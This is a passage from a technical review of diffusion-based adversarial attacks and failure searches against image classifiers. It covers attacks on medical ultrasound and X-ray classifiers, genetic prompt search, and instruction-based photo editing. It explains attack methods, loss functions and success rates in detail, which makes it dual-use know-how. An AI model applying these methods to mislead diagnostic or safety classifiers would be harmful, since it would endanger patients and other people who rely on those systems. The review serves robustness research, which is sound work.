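No experiment separates these explanations. The ultrasound classifiers also seem easy to fool by other means. Diff-PGD, which runs a pixel attack through a diffusion model, reached 100% against two of the three classifiers on every dataset. So the high rates don't show that text embeddings are especially good to search. Prompt2Perturb's clearer advantage is that its images look more like the originals. Its LPIPS distance, which compares images by the features that a neural network extracts, was 0.13, against 0.30 for Diff-PGD, on the same dataset with a DenseNet-121 classifier.

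However, an altered image can be similar to the original without supporting the same diagnosis. Anyone can see that a hamster has become a human, but few people can tell whether a benign tumor now looks malignant. Medghalchi and colleagues report automatic similarity scores but no readings by clinicians. They explain that their low-noise steps affect edges, textures and fine structure. Radiologists use a tumor's edge as one sign of whether it is malignant, so the attack may alter details that the diagnosis depends on.

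Even an expert's reading is a weaker standard for medical scans than for everyday objects. In one of the datasets, the original labels come from biopsies, but an altered scan has no tissue to test, so the best available label is a specialist's reading of it.

In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) asked a clinician for such readings. Their attack resembles Prompt2Perturb. It adds noise to a real X-ray and reconstructs it with a frozen Stable Diffusion model, using the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where "t" is a placeholder token with a learned meaning. The gradient again updates the text encoder. One version is designed to flip a single diagnosis, and another to make the classifier miss every disease listed for the patient.

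They measure the damage with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUROC of a DenseNet fell from 0.79 to 0.39. Degrading the images would only push the AUROC towards 0.5, so 0.39 means that the attack often reversed the ranking. For a DenseNet classifying many diseases at once, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.49.

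The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the attacked atelectasis images but only 73.8% of the multi-disease ones. The attack may therefore have changed what the X-ray shows in roughly a quarter of the multi-disease images, so a classifier that changed its answer on those images was not clearly wrong.

Some of those changed readings could come from the clinician rather than the attack, since doctors do not always read the same X-ray the same way twice. The same clinician could reread unaltered X-rays, without being told which they were, to show how often this happens. Each X-ray could also be reconstructed with the ordinary prompt to see how often a benign edit changes the reading and the prediction. Pal and colleagues compare the attacked images only with the originals, though they do say that the study needs more radiologists and a measure of their agreement.

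### Attributes and backgrounds

*SemDiff* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches over named attributes, such as "smiling" or "foggy". (This is a different group from the Dai and colleagues who made guidance adversarial.) Text is used only beforehand, to define the attributes. The search then varies the strengths of those attributes inside the image network.

For each attribute, Dai and colleagues train a small network that shifts the deepest features of the denoising network. For pointed ears, they describe the change with the phrases "dog" and "dog with pointed ears of cat". One loss uses CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space, to make the picture change in the same direction as the text. A second loss trains the shift to fool the attacked classifier.

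The attack then generates a picture and adjusts the weights $w_i$ of all the shifts together, at several denoising steps:

$$\min_{w}\; \text{CE}(f(P), y_{\text{target}}) + \lambda_1\,\text{CE}(g(P), y_{\text{source}}) + \lambda_2 \sum_i |w_i|.$$

CE is cross-entropy, and $P$ is the network's current prediction of the finished picture. The first term makes the attacked classifier $f$ output a particular wrong label. The second makes another classifier, $g$, output the requested class, much as in the loss of Song and colleagues. The third keeps the changes small.

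In a test that aimed to make dogs a classifier would label as cats, the attack succeeded on 95.4% of pictures against a ResNet-50 and 94.6% against a vision transformer. Three of the four attributes were a cat's fur, short snout and pointed ears. The weights in the published example are small, and the animal still looks like a dog. But making the dog more like a cat brings the attack closer to its goal, so semantic drift is a serious worry. The paper reports automatic quality scores for the pictures instead of human labels. A second classifier may also accept an animal that people find ambiguous.

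The risk is lower with general attributes such as sun, fog and blur, because they don't give an object the features of another class. With these attributes, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time against ResNet-50 on ImageNet classes. The attribute names only partly describe the changes, because each shift was also trained to fool the classifier. In a test on faces, the full method succeeded every time, while shifts trained on the text alone succeeded 76.6% of the time and needed an average weight more than twice as large.

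Unlike a search over 768 unnamed numbers, the text-only shifts can still show what a classifier relies on. In the same test, which aimed to have women's faces labelled male, changing only the smile succeeded 90.6% of the time, and changing only the jawline 45.6%. Dai and colleagues suspect that a classifier treats a missing smile as a sign of a man because men smile less in the photographs.

Another way to protect the requested class is to change only the background. In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) do this with real photographs. One model outlines the main object, and another captions the photograph. A version of Stable Diffusion trained to fill in missing parts of images then paints a new background from the caption. To make the background adversarial, they optimize the text embedding and the partly denoised array together for 30 iterations to raise ResNet-50's loss.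 Optimizing only one of the two fooled the classifier less often, so the joint results do not show what the text embedding can do by itself.

On 1,000 photographs, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 98.5% to 2.0%. Six classifiers not used in the search fell from more than 95% each to about 25% on average. Unlike SD-NAE, the experiment also includes a benign edit, in which the same system paints a background from the unoptimized caption. ResNet-50 still classified 93.9% of these images correctly, so repainting the background accounts for fewer than five points of the drop and the optimization accounts for the rest.

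The mask protects the label well but does not guarantee that it stays correct. The image model takes the mask as an input, and the algorithm does not paste the original object back into the finished picture, so details of the object can change. Malik and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting photographs with clean outlines. The new background can also contain other objects. If the search adds a candle beside a dog, "candle" is the wrong label for the main object, but it does describe something in the picture.

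They also tested a competing method called LANCE, which rewrites the caption of a photograph and edits the whole image to match. They hid the backgrounds of the original and edited photographs and showed only the objects to seven classifiers. Average accuracy was 84.4% on the original objects and 71.6% on the edited ones. LANCE had therefore altered the objects themselves, and some of the errors it caused were unrelated to the background.

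### Keeping the text and changing the sampling

InSUR, the attack of Hu and colleagues, adjusts the array between denoising steps and leaves the prompt and its text embedding unchanged. They avoid sending a gradient back through the whole chain because such a search can exploit weaknesses in the generator as easily as in the classifier. Earlier attacks on the sampling avoided that problem by giving the classifier the noisy, half-finished array. Hu and colleagues point out that a direction that fools the classifier at that stage may no longer work once the picture is finished.

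InSUR uses a rough preview of the final picture instead:

$$g(x_t) = f_{\Delta T_1} \circ \cdots \circ f_{\Delta T_k}(x_t), \qquad k \le 4.$$

Each $f$ is a denoising step that skips many noise levels, and together these steps turn $x_t$ into a clean image. The program gives this preview to the classifier and uses the gradient to adjust $x_t$. It then takes one ordinary denoising step and makes a new preview.

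In one comparison, with a vision transformer guiding the search, the success rate averaged over six classifiers was 43.3% without a preview, 54.7% with a one-jump preview and 60.1% with up to four jumps. SemDiff also benefits from a preview. When Dai and colleagues judged the half-finished array instead of the predicted final picture, their success rate on faces fell from 100% to 65.7%. An estimate of the finished picture seems to give a much better gradient than the noisy array, whichever variable the search adjusts.

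To keep the image's true label from changing, InSUR also generates a reference image from the same starting point and prompt, without the attack. At each step, it limits how far the attacked image's array can differ from the reference image's. With ResNet-50 guiding the search, the attacked and reference images had an average structural similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.43 for SD-NAE. Although its attack changed the images less, InSUR fooled the six classifiers more often, at 62.0% compared with 47.4%.

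A nearby twin makes drift less likely, but nobody labelled the pictures, and a small change can matter when the twin is already ambiguous. The limit also narrows the range of scenes the search can find. The published examples show fog around a castle and new lighting on a jellyfish, whereas SD-NAE can change the whole composition.

Hu and colleagues also tried coarser labels, so that confusions between similar classes would not count as successful attacks. They took these labels from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific and that also supplied ImageNet's classes. They manually removed categories that were too broad, chose the lowest remaining category on each path through the hierarchy, and dropped any chosen category that lay beneath another. The coarser label for a canoe is "boat", so an attack on a canoe image succeeds only if the classifier predicts a class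 outside that category.

Under this rule, InSUR's rate fell from 62.0% to 47.9%, and SD-NAE's fell by a similar amount. The rule excludes some real errors, such as a canoe labelled as a speedboat, but the remaining errors are harder to dismiss as trivial.

However, it does not detect semantic drift. If the image shows an empty lake instead of a boat, the correct prediction "lakeside" falls outside the boat category and counts as a success. A canoe with a visible paddle is also a problem, because "paddle" is another ImageNet class.

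The table lists what each attack searches, how it tries to preserve the label and how its inventors checked the result.

| Attack | What the search changes | What should hold the label | Wrong label sought | Check on the images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SD-MIAE | Token embedding, then pixels | Limit on pixel changes | Any; a chosen one in a side test | Researchers, by hand |
| Prompt2Perturb | Text encoder, and so the text embedding | Real scan with little added noise | Any | Similarity scores |
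| Pal and colleagues | Text encoder, with a learned placeholder token | Real X-ray | Flipped or missed diagnosis | One clinician, plus similarity scores |
| SemDiff | Strengths of named attributes | Second classifier and a penalty on large changes | A chosen one | Quality scores |
| ObjectCompose | Text embedding and partly denoised array | Mask around the object | Any | Image-quality score |
| InSUR | Partly denoised array, with the text fixed | Limit on distance from an unattacked twin | Any, or any outside the broader category | Similarity to the twin |

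## Searching for the words of a prompt

Optimizing an embedding requires the image model's weights, and the companies behind commercial generators such as Midjourney and DALL·E 3 keep theirs private. A search over words works on these generators because it only requires submitting prompts and receiving pictures, which customers can do. The description it finds can also guide a search for photographs of the same scene.

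Even an attacker who has all the weights can't simply follow a gradient from one word to the next, because a small step away from the vector for "sunny" doesn't land on another word. The attack SAGE still uses gradients to guide its choice of words. Trying whole prompts and comparing the results is simpler, but a template with seven gaps and eight possible words for each gap allows about 2.1 million prompts, which is too many to test. A generator also produces a different picture each time, so judging a single prompt takes several pictures.

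### Breeding prompts

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a small population of prompts, recombines the better ones and discards the worse. In their main experiment, the prompt template names an animal and leaves seven gaps: number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. Each gap has its own word list. The weather list has eight words, including "sunny", "foggy" and "humid". They wrote these lists by hand and had GPT-4 write similar ones for other subjects. The fixed part of the template specifies that the animal should face forward and fill most of the scene, which gives some protection against semantic drift.

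The algorithm scores each prompt $p$ by its fitness:

$$\mathbb{F}(p) = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}}(p)}{N(p)} + \lambda\,\cos\big(E_I(G(p)),\, E_T(g)\big).$$

The first term is the raw fooling rate, the share of the prompt's pictures that the classifier labels as something other than the requested animal. The second term is meant to keep the animal in the picture. It uses CLIP's image encoder $E_I$ and text encoder $E_T$ to measure how well the pictures match a plain caption $g$, such as "a photo of a cat". The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1.

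Here is one generation with a shorter template and a population of two. The counts and similarities are invented.

| Prompt | Mislabelled | CLIP similarity | Fitness | Chance in each draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent: a white cat sleeping on a sunny day | 2 of 8 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 35% |
| Parent: a green cat stretching on a foggy day | 4 of 8 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 65% |
| Child: a white cat stretching on a foggy day | 7 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 77% |
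| Child: a green cat sleeping on a humid day | 2 of 8 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 23% |

The algorithm draws parents with probability proportional to their fitness. Suppose it draws one of each. In the crossover step, a child takes each word from one parent or the other at random. One child gets "white" from the first parent and "stretching" and "foggy" from the second. The other child gets "green", "sleeping" and "sunny". Each word then has a small chance of mutating into another word from the same list, and here "sunny" becomes "humid".

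The generator makes eight pictures for each child, the classifier labels them, and a second random draw picks the survivors. The white stretching cat has a 77% chance of filling each of the two places in the next generation, and so a 59% chance of filling both.

Finally, the algorithm takes the prompt with the lowest fitness, picks two of its words at random and deletes them from the word lists. Here it might delete "green" and "humid". This step can delete a useful word because it appeared in a poor prompt.

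For each animal, the real search used 20 prompts, eight pictures per prompt and eight generations, or about 1,280 pictures. Each word had a 1% chance of mutating. With seven words in each of 20 prompts, about 1.4 words changed per generation, so nearly all of the progress came from recombining the words in the starting prompts.

To measure the effect of deleting words, Zhu and colleagues stopped the search at a 70% fooling rate, and found that deletion cut the number of queries from 201 to 127. The size of this saving is hard to explain. If the program deletes a word only from the lists and leaves it in the surviving prompts, the deletion can affect the search only through those 1.4 mutations. Either the program also removes the word from the prompts, or much of the difference is due to chance.

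### What the search found

Zhu and colleagues attacked two versions of ResNet-101, which has more layers than ResNet-50. One was trained on ImageNet, and they had trained the other further on a balanced set of images of ten animals. They compared the genetic search with plain prompts such as "generate an image of dog", random words in the same template, and combinatorial testing, which spreads its prompts evenly over the possible word combinations. The table gives raw fooling rates averaged over the ten animals.

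| Prompts | Trained on ImageNet | Trained further on ten animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Random words | 36.5% | 29.3% |
| Combinatorial testing | 37.6% | 31.5% |
| Genetic search | 84.7% | 85.7% |

The random words are the fairer baseline. Without any search, they raised the rate by 32 points over plain prompts, and the genetic algorithm added another 48. The results differed widely between animals. For the ImageNet-trained version, the classifier mislabeled 76.5% of the dog pictures but only 3.0% of the chicken pictures when the prompts used random words. With the genetic search, it mislabeled 89.4% of the dogs and 77.2% of the chickens.

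ImageNet has 118 dog categories but only one for horses, so its labels could have caused some of the errors. The second version of the classifier has one label per animal, and the search did just as well against it.

Zhu and colleagues then took 198 mislabelled pictures from the most successful prompts and counted the words in those prompts. "Green" appeared in 61.0% of the prompts, "stretching" in 53.3%, "two" in 50.5% and "foggy" in 46.3%. If all eight weather words had been equally common, "foggy" would have appeared in 12.5%.

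In a population of 20, a word that doesn't fool the classifier can still become common because it appeared beside an effective one in an early prompt. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested the frequent words in 12 new prompts, such as one for a dog wearing clothes on a foggy day. The classifier mislabelled 72.9% of the 48 pictures, compared with 29.3% for random words. The frequent words raise the fooling rate as a group, but the test didn't measure how much each one contributes.

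### Difficult scenes or missing animals

All of these rates compare the prediction with the requested class, so they do not show whether a picture of "two green sheep stretching on a foggy day" contains anything people would call a sheep.

Zhu and colleagues ran the search with and without the CLIP term, stopping each search once the fooling rate passed 70%. Ten volunteers then rated 50 pictures from each search from 1 to 10 for how strongly the requested animal was present. The average rating was 8.1 with the CLIP term and 3.3 without it. Without the term, the search evidently passed 70% largely by finding prompts that the generator drew badly. The low rating is clear evidence of semantic drift, which occurred even though every prompt named the animal and asked for it to dominate the scene.

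The average score of 8.1 is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many of the mislabelled pictures people would reject. All 50 pictures could be fairly clear, or three quarters could score 10 and the rest 2.4. If people rejected a quarter of the mislabelled pictures, the fooling rate would fall from 84.7% to about 64%.

The CLIP term's effect is also surprisingly large. CLIP similarities usually lie between about 0.15 and 0.35, even for images and captions that match well. With a weight of 0.1, showing a clear cat rather than no cat adds perhaps 0.01 to the fitness, whereas one more mislabelled picture out of eight adds 0.125. When fitness only sets the odds of being selected, a difference of 0.01 should barely matter. The program may rescale the similarity, or the two searches may have differed by chance.

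Photographs provide better evidence about the cause because no generator was involved. Zhu and colleagues found 50 images by searching Google with the frequent words, as in "A cat is stretching", and 50 with random words. ResNet-101 mislabelled 42% of the first group and 14% of the second. The 95% interval for the difference is about 11 to 45 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Photographs of green horses are rare, so this result is presumably better evidence about fog and posture than about colour.

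The rates for photographs are roughly half those for generated pictures, both with random words (14% against 29.3%) and with frequent words (42% against 72.9%). Missing or badly drawn animals could explain part of the gap. A search engine may also return clearer or more conventional scenes than the prompt describes.

The prompts also worked with generators not used in the search. ResNet-101 mislabeled 93% of new Midjourney pictures made from prompts found using Midjourney, and the same prompts had success rates of 73% with Stable Diffusion and 63% with DALL·E 3. All three rates are well above the roughly 30% for random words on Midjourney, but a proper comparison would need a random-word baseline for each generator.

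Pictures evolved to fool ResNet also fooled eleven other classifiers at rates of 86% to 92%. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that different architectures share weaknesses, but semantic drift could also explain it, as with SD-NAE. Pictures evolved to fool ConvNeXt-L, which Zhu and colleagues describe as adversarially trained, fooled it 77% of the time but fooled nine of the eleven other classifiers more often. The search therefore found pictures that are hard for classifiers in general, or that don't show the animal, rather than a weakness specific to ConvNeXt-L.

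The requested class is even less reliable as a label when the subject is a person. A genetic search against a classifier of human race reached 89%, and prompts built from the animal experiment's frequent words reached 53.3%, compared with 25.0% for random words. The "correct" answer was always the race named in the prompt, but people looking at the picture might well disagree with the prompt or with each other.

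### Covering a whole range of scenes

A genetic search concentrates on prompts similar to those that have already produced mislabeled images, so it can miss whole sections of the word lists. Someone deciding whether a classifier is safe to use in a car also wants to know how it performs on the scenes the search missed.

In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) first list the conditions that matter. For minivans, they chose viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which give 18,720 combinations, which they call subgroups. A full test with 16 pictures per subgroup would take about 300,000 pictures.

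Combinatorial testing reduced the number of subgroups to 1,230, or 19,680 pictures. It selects subgroups so that every possible combination of values for any three conditions appears at least once. For example, "rear view, orange, snowy" must appear somewhere, but not with every size and background. The method can therefore miss an error that requires four or five particular conditions at once.

Metzen and colleagues took two precautions against semantic drift. They increased the weight of the word "minivan" in the text encoding by half, so that the generator would draw the vehicle more reliably. They also ranked subgroups by the median classifier score over the 16 pictures instead of the mean, so that a few pictures without a minivan would have little effect on the ranking.

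One of the worst prompts was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". VGG16, an older convolutional network, labeled 25% of new pictures from this prompt "snowplow". The vision transformer ViT-B/16 made the same mistake on 300 of 1,000 pictures. Changing one condition at a time did not mislead the transformer. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and in snow than minivans are, and that the rear view hides the plow that would distinguish them.

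ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, classified only 1% of the same pictures as snowplows. If the pictures had really shown snowplows, ConvNeXt-B should have recognized them too, so VGG16 probably did mislabel them. This disagreement between classifiers is more informative than the uniformly high transfer rates of Zhu and colleagues.

Metzen and colleagues also found 16 matching photographs in LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned web images, and filtered them by hand. ConvNeXt-B classified six of them as snowplows, and VGG16 classified eight that way. So the weakness exists in photographs too, but ConvNeXt-B's 1% on generated pictures did not predict its performance on photographs well. Sixteen photographs are too few for a precise rate, and ranking photographs by their CLIP similarity to the prompt may have favoured vehicles that look like snowplows.

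A similar test on pictures of people found a more harmful error. For some subgroups, including elderly African people with long hair, one classifier predicted "ape" for up to 25% of the pictures. It labeled most other subgroups correctly.

To test whether the method finds real errors, Metzen and colleagues built classifiers with known weaknesses, such as mistaking a particular colour and type of car in a particular setting for a truck. The method usually ranked the planted subgroup near the top of 100. It worked much better with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with version 2, which they attribute to version 1.5 following the prompts more faithfully. If the generated minivans aren't orange, for example, the method can't detect that the classifier has difficulty with orange minivans. They also acknowledge that the method reports a false error when most of a subgroup's pictures lack the requested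 object, and that only a human check can reliably catch this.

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used such a check. Each prompt paired one of 113 objects with one of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures or 32 materials, as in "A backpack in the wheat field". CLIP classified about 94% to 96% of the resulting pictures correctly, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. Changing a single attribute therefore seldom produces a difficult picture, in line with the minivan experiment.

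To get a difficult test set, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that four known classifiers all mislabelled. This also raises the share of pictures that the generator drew wrongly. Suppose a classifier's label differs from the prompt on 5% of all pictures, and 2% of all pictures don't show the requested object. If the classifier disagrees with the prompt on every misdrawn picture, those pictures make up 40% of its apparent errors. Requiring four classifiers to disagree with the prompt raises that share further, because all four will do so on a misdrawn picture.

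Graduate students reviewed the pictures first. Ten paid workers then judged each picture, answering whether they could recognize the named object and whether the object in the picture could be used as the named object. The tasks also included a clear example of the object, a picture of something else and two repeated pictures, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed on these. In total, 679 workers completed 1,540 tasks with 91.09% agreement. The test set contains 4,835 pictures.

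Asking workers is a much stronger check than a CLIP score, but the questions were lenient. A worker who reads "chair" before seeing an odd object may recognize it as one when someone without the hint would not. The question about use also allowed workers to accept objects that work as a chair without looking like one. Defining a chair by its use is reasonable, but an image classifier may not be able to learn that definition from photographs.

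ResNet-101's accuracy fell from 67.7% on ImageNet to 12.6% on ImageNet-D. The researchers had selected the ImageNet-D pictures for their difficulty, so the lower figure does not estimate the model's accuracy on unusual scenes in general. A version of CLIP scored 21.9% on ImageNet-D but 11.1% on ImageNet photographs selected in the same way, so the selection accounts for much of the difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues had models that answer questions in words choose between the correct label and CLIP's most confident wrong label, so the baseline for these models is 50%, the score expected from guessing. LLaVA scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, while a later version, LLaVA-1.5, scored 72.0%.

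### Starting from the failures

Word lists restrict a search to conditions someone thought of in advance. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) instead get their descriptions from the classifier's failures. They start with a plain prompt, such as one for a realistic photograph of a fly, and generate images with the model Imagen until a ResNet-50 misclassifies some of them. A second model, Flamingo, captions the misclassified images. Imagen then generates new images from each caption to test whether the description leads to more errors. The program then shortens the caption by testing its sentences separately and dropping adjectives.

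A prediction counted as an error only if the classifier's top three labels included neither the requested label nor a close relative in WordNet. For ordinary flies, the classifier made such an error on 0.48% of the pictures and predicted "bee" on 0.0014%. When the prompt placed the fly on a flower, the rates rose to 4.11% and 0.72%. For crayfish, adding a net raised the rate of "chainlink fence" from 0.00047% to 1.73%, a 3,721-fold increase.

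The multiples are so large mainly because the starting rates are tiny. Wiles and colleagues needed about 4.3 million pictures of ordinary crayfish to find 20 that the classifier called a chainlink fence. Even with the net, the classifier made that error on fewer than one picture in fifty. These rates aren't comparable with Zhu and colleagues' 84.7%, which counts any wrong label and comes from prompts that combine several changes.

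Generator errors are a serious concern at rates this low. Wiles and colleagues inspected 2,000 Imagen pictures, ten for each of 200 labels, and found that 3.95% didn't show the requested object and 1.45% showed something from a different family. Both figures exceed the 0.48% error rate for ordinary flies. The mistakes were unevenly spread, and only porcupines were consistently wrong, so Imagen may almost never misdraw a fly. But ten correct pictures of a label are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%. The inspection also used simple prompts, and a prompt for a fly on a flower could more easily lead the generator to draw a bee.

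Photographs support some of the discoveries. In Google searches of 30 images each, the number of flies labelled as bees rose from zero to two when the search mentioned a flower, and the number of crayfish labelled as chainlink fences rose from zero to four when it mentioned a net. In a larger test with 100 images per search, flying robins were labelled as hummingbirds 10.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% for robins in general. But for most of the 36 confusions that Wiles and colleagues tested this way, no photograph from either search produced the error. They attribute this to the small number of photographs, which is plausible for confusions this rare.

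The automatic search can also miss a scene that causes more errors. For Persian cats, it found that a green background makes the label "snow leopard" more likely, with 0.0032% of pictures mislabeled that way. When the researchers tried snow themselves, that rate was 0.016%, and the overall error rate rose from 0.64% to 8.15%.

AdaVision, introduced in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), searches existing images instead of generating them. A person names a topic, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision uses CLIP to retrieve matching images from LAION-5B. The person marks the classifier's answer on a few of them as right or wrong, or marks the image as off-topic. The next round looks for images that resemble both the topic's description and the earlier failures, so the search moves towards difficult images. A person checks the images before they count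 as errors, so the results are verified fooling rates.

Gao and colleagues evaluated 30 topics for six ImageNet classes, including bananas and brooms, on 50 new images each. They counted a prediction as correct if it named any object in the image. ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, failed on 28.47% of these images and on 1.33% of images from searches on the class name alone. A ResNet-50 failed on 56.93% and 15.7%, even though people had found the topics by testing the transformer. This evidence that failures transfer between models is more convincing than evidence from unchecked generated pictures, because people had confirmed what these images showed.

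Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with Domino, an automatic method that groups a classifier's existing errors and captions each group. Many of Domino's captions were nonsense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", and the transformer's error rates on the coherent topics were only 7% to 9%. However, AdaVision can find only what people have photographed and CLIP can retrieve. CLIP handles complicated descriptions poorly, so it would have difficulty retrieving a small orange minivan seen from behind in a snowy forest.

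### Language models as prompt writers

AdaVision also used a language model, GPT-3, to suggest topics to search. GPT-3 responded to requests, such as one for conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see, and generated new topics from those that had already produced many failures. People then chose which suggestions to pursue. In a study with 40 participants, the full system helped people find nearly twice as many failures as a plain CLIP search. Twelve participants found at least two distinct weaknesses with the full system, compared with one using the plain search.

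It is unclear how much of this was due to GPT-3, because the plain version also lacked the automatic labels and the retrieval based on earlier failures. In a separate test on 12 fixed topics without GPT-3, that retrieval alone found significantly more failures.

Later systems use the language model for more of the steps. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses GPT to compare pairs of images and list the attributes on which they differ, and to suggest attributes that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. GPT then tags every image in a test set, and a program searches for combinations of tags on which the classifier does badly.

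Adding a tag can never increase the number of matching images, so the program doesn't need to check every combination. If only eight images show a white dog in snow, no more than eight show a white dog in snow at night. The program drops any combination with fewer than ten images, along with all more specific combinations that include it. In the experiments, this made the search 510 times faster than checking every combination. The search found about 500 weak combinations for CLIP.

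Some of those may be due to chance. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of all images. A random group of ten will contain at least five errors about 3% of the time, so about 33 of 1,000 unrelated groups would look like serious weaknesses. Metzen and colleagues dealt with this by generating hundreds of new pictures for the subgroups they reported. Chen and colleagues also predict weak combinations that are missing from the test set, and in their experiments a classifier's performance fell by up to 64.6% on these.

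Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, have a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run the whole investigation. It proposes an attribute that a vision model might rely on, writes prompts or edits images to test the idea, examines the scores and revises its explanation. Once it has settled on an explanation, a separate copy of Claude writes two sets of prompts that name the same object, only one of which includes the suspected attribute. The image generator Flux makes images from both sets, and if their scores are too close, the agent starts another round. Most investigations ended after two to four rounds.

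Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 artificial models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from a beach. The agent did better than versions that couldn't revise their conclusions. On real models, it found that CLIP recognizes teachers by classroom backgrounds and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

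The second finding would show a clear fault, since a person can be a pedestrian without a crosswalk. The finding about teachers is harder to judge, because a picture taken outside a classroom may have little in it to show that an adult is a teacher, and people might not use the label either. Comparing the two sets shows that the score depends on the classroom, but someone has to label the pictures before a low score counts as a mistake.

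The generator can also fail on unusual combinations of words. *FailureAtlas* (2025) describes a search through combinations of objects and 437 attributes for prompts that image generators draw incorrectly. The program generates several pictures per prompt (25, for example), and a multimodal language model checks whether they match the description. The program then flags any combination whose success rate is too low. This procedure closely resembles a search for classifier errors, but it tests the generator instead.

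## Editing photographs by instruction

When an attacker searches over prompts, the generator may never draw the requested object. An attacker who edits a photograph starts from a picture that people have already labelled, though the object may not survive the edit. The attacker also doesn't need to describe the whole scene, since an instruction such as "make it in snow" is enough.

### How the editing model uses a photograph

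The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) lists *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) as the first study to train a model on instructions of this kind. No large collection of pictures, instructions and edited results existed for training, so Brooks and colleagues generated one. They wrote 700 examples by hand and used them to train GPT-3 to turn a caption into an editing instruction and a caption for the edited picture. Given a caption about a girl riding a horse, for example, GPT-3 produced an instruction to have her ride a dragon and a new caption to match.

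Stable Diffusion then generated a picture from each caption. The two pictures shared cross-attention weights for part of the denoising, which kept them alike apart from the edit. The right amount of sharing varies by edit, so the researchers generated 100 pairs of pictures for each pair of captions, varying the amount. They used CLIP to select the pairs in which the change between the pictures matched the change between the captions. This gave them more than 450,000 training examples.

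The instruction reaches the image network through the text encoder and cross-attention, just as a prompt does. An encoder compresses the photograph to an array of the same size as the noisy array, and the network receives the two stacked together. At every denoising step, the network therefore receives the photograph's content for each location along with the noisy values there.

During training, Brooks and colleagues blanked out the photograph in 5% of the examples, the instruction in another 5%, and both in a further 5%. The network can therefore predict the noise with no conditioning, with the photograph alone, or with the photograph and the instruction. The sampler combines the three predictions:

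$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\,[\epsilon(I,\varnothing)-\epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing)] + s_T\,[\epsilon(I,T)-\epsilon(I,\varnothing)].$$

Here $I$ is the photograph, $T$ the instruction and $\varnothing$ a blank. The first bracket is the difference the photograph makes, and raising the image guidance strength $s_I$ keeps the result closer to the photograph. The second bracket is the further difference the instruction makes once the network has the photograph, and raising the text guidance strength $s_T$ makes the edit stronger. Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with $s_I$ between 1 and 1.5 and $s_T$ between 5 and 10, and they adjusted both for each picture.

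Nothing in this design makes the model preserve the main object's class. The model even learns to replace objects from some of its training examples, such as the horse that becomes a dragon. Brooks and colleagues show cases in which it changed far too much of the picture or edited the wrong object. Even a benign edit can therefore cause semantic drift.

### The search inside Instruct2Attack

In *Instruct2Attack*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) use this editor to attack classifiers. They keep the instruction's wording fixed during the search. Four of their instructions are handwritten and apply to any photograph: "make it in snow", "make it at night", "make it a sketch painting" and "make it a vintage photo".

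GPT-4 writes a fifth instruction for each photograph, using an automatic caption, the true class and 50 handwritten examples. Its prompt forbids changing the main object's category or typical attributes (a green mamba should stay green) and asks for a plausible scene. These rules apply only to the instruction's wording, so they can't ensure that the edited picture still shows the right class. The instruction itself can also be confusing despite the rules. For a picture of a baby's crib, GPT-4 proposed adding a teddy bear, which is also an ImageNet class.

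The search adjusts two arrays, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whose values lie between 0 and 1. They weaken the two kinds of guidance at each position in the compressed image:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\,\alpha\odot[\epsilon(I,\varnothing)-\epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing)] + s_T\,\beta\odot[\epsilon(I,T)-\epsilon(I,\varnothing)].$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in an array multiplies the number at the same position in the bracket. The photographs are 256 × 256 pixels and compress to 32 × 32 × 4 numbers, so each array has 4,096 values. The same two arrays apply at all 20 denoising steps, with $s_I = 1.5$ and $s_T = 7.5$.

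In an invented example, the network predicts 0.2 at one position with no conditioning, 0.6 with the photograph, and 0.7 with the photograph and the instruction. The ordinary edit uses 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.4 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.55. Setting $\beta$ to 0 removes the instruction's effect at that position and leaves 0.8. If $\alpha$ also drops to 0.5, the result is 0.5, below the 0.6 predicted from the photograph without any exaggeration. Any $\alpha$ below two thirds weakens the photograph's influence in this way, and at 0 the photograph no longer contributes through image guidance.

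To keep the result similar to the photograph, Liu and colleagues limit LPIPS ("learned perceptual image patch similarity"), the feature-based distance that Medghalchi and colleagues also reported. If $\phi$ is the network that extracts the features, here the early classifier AlexNet, the distance is

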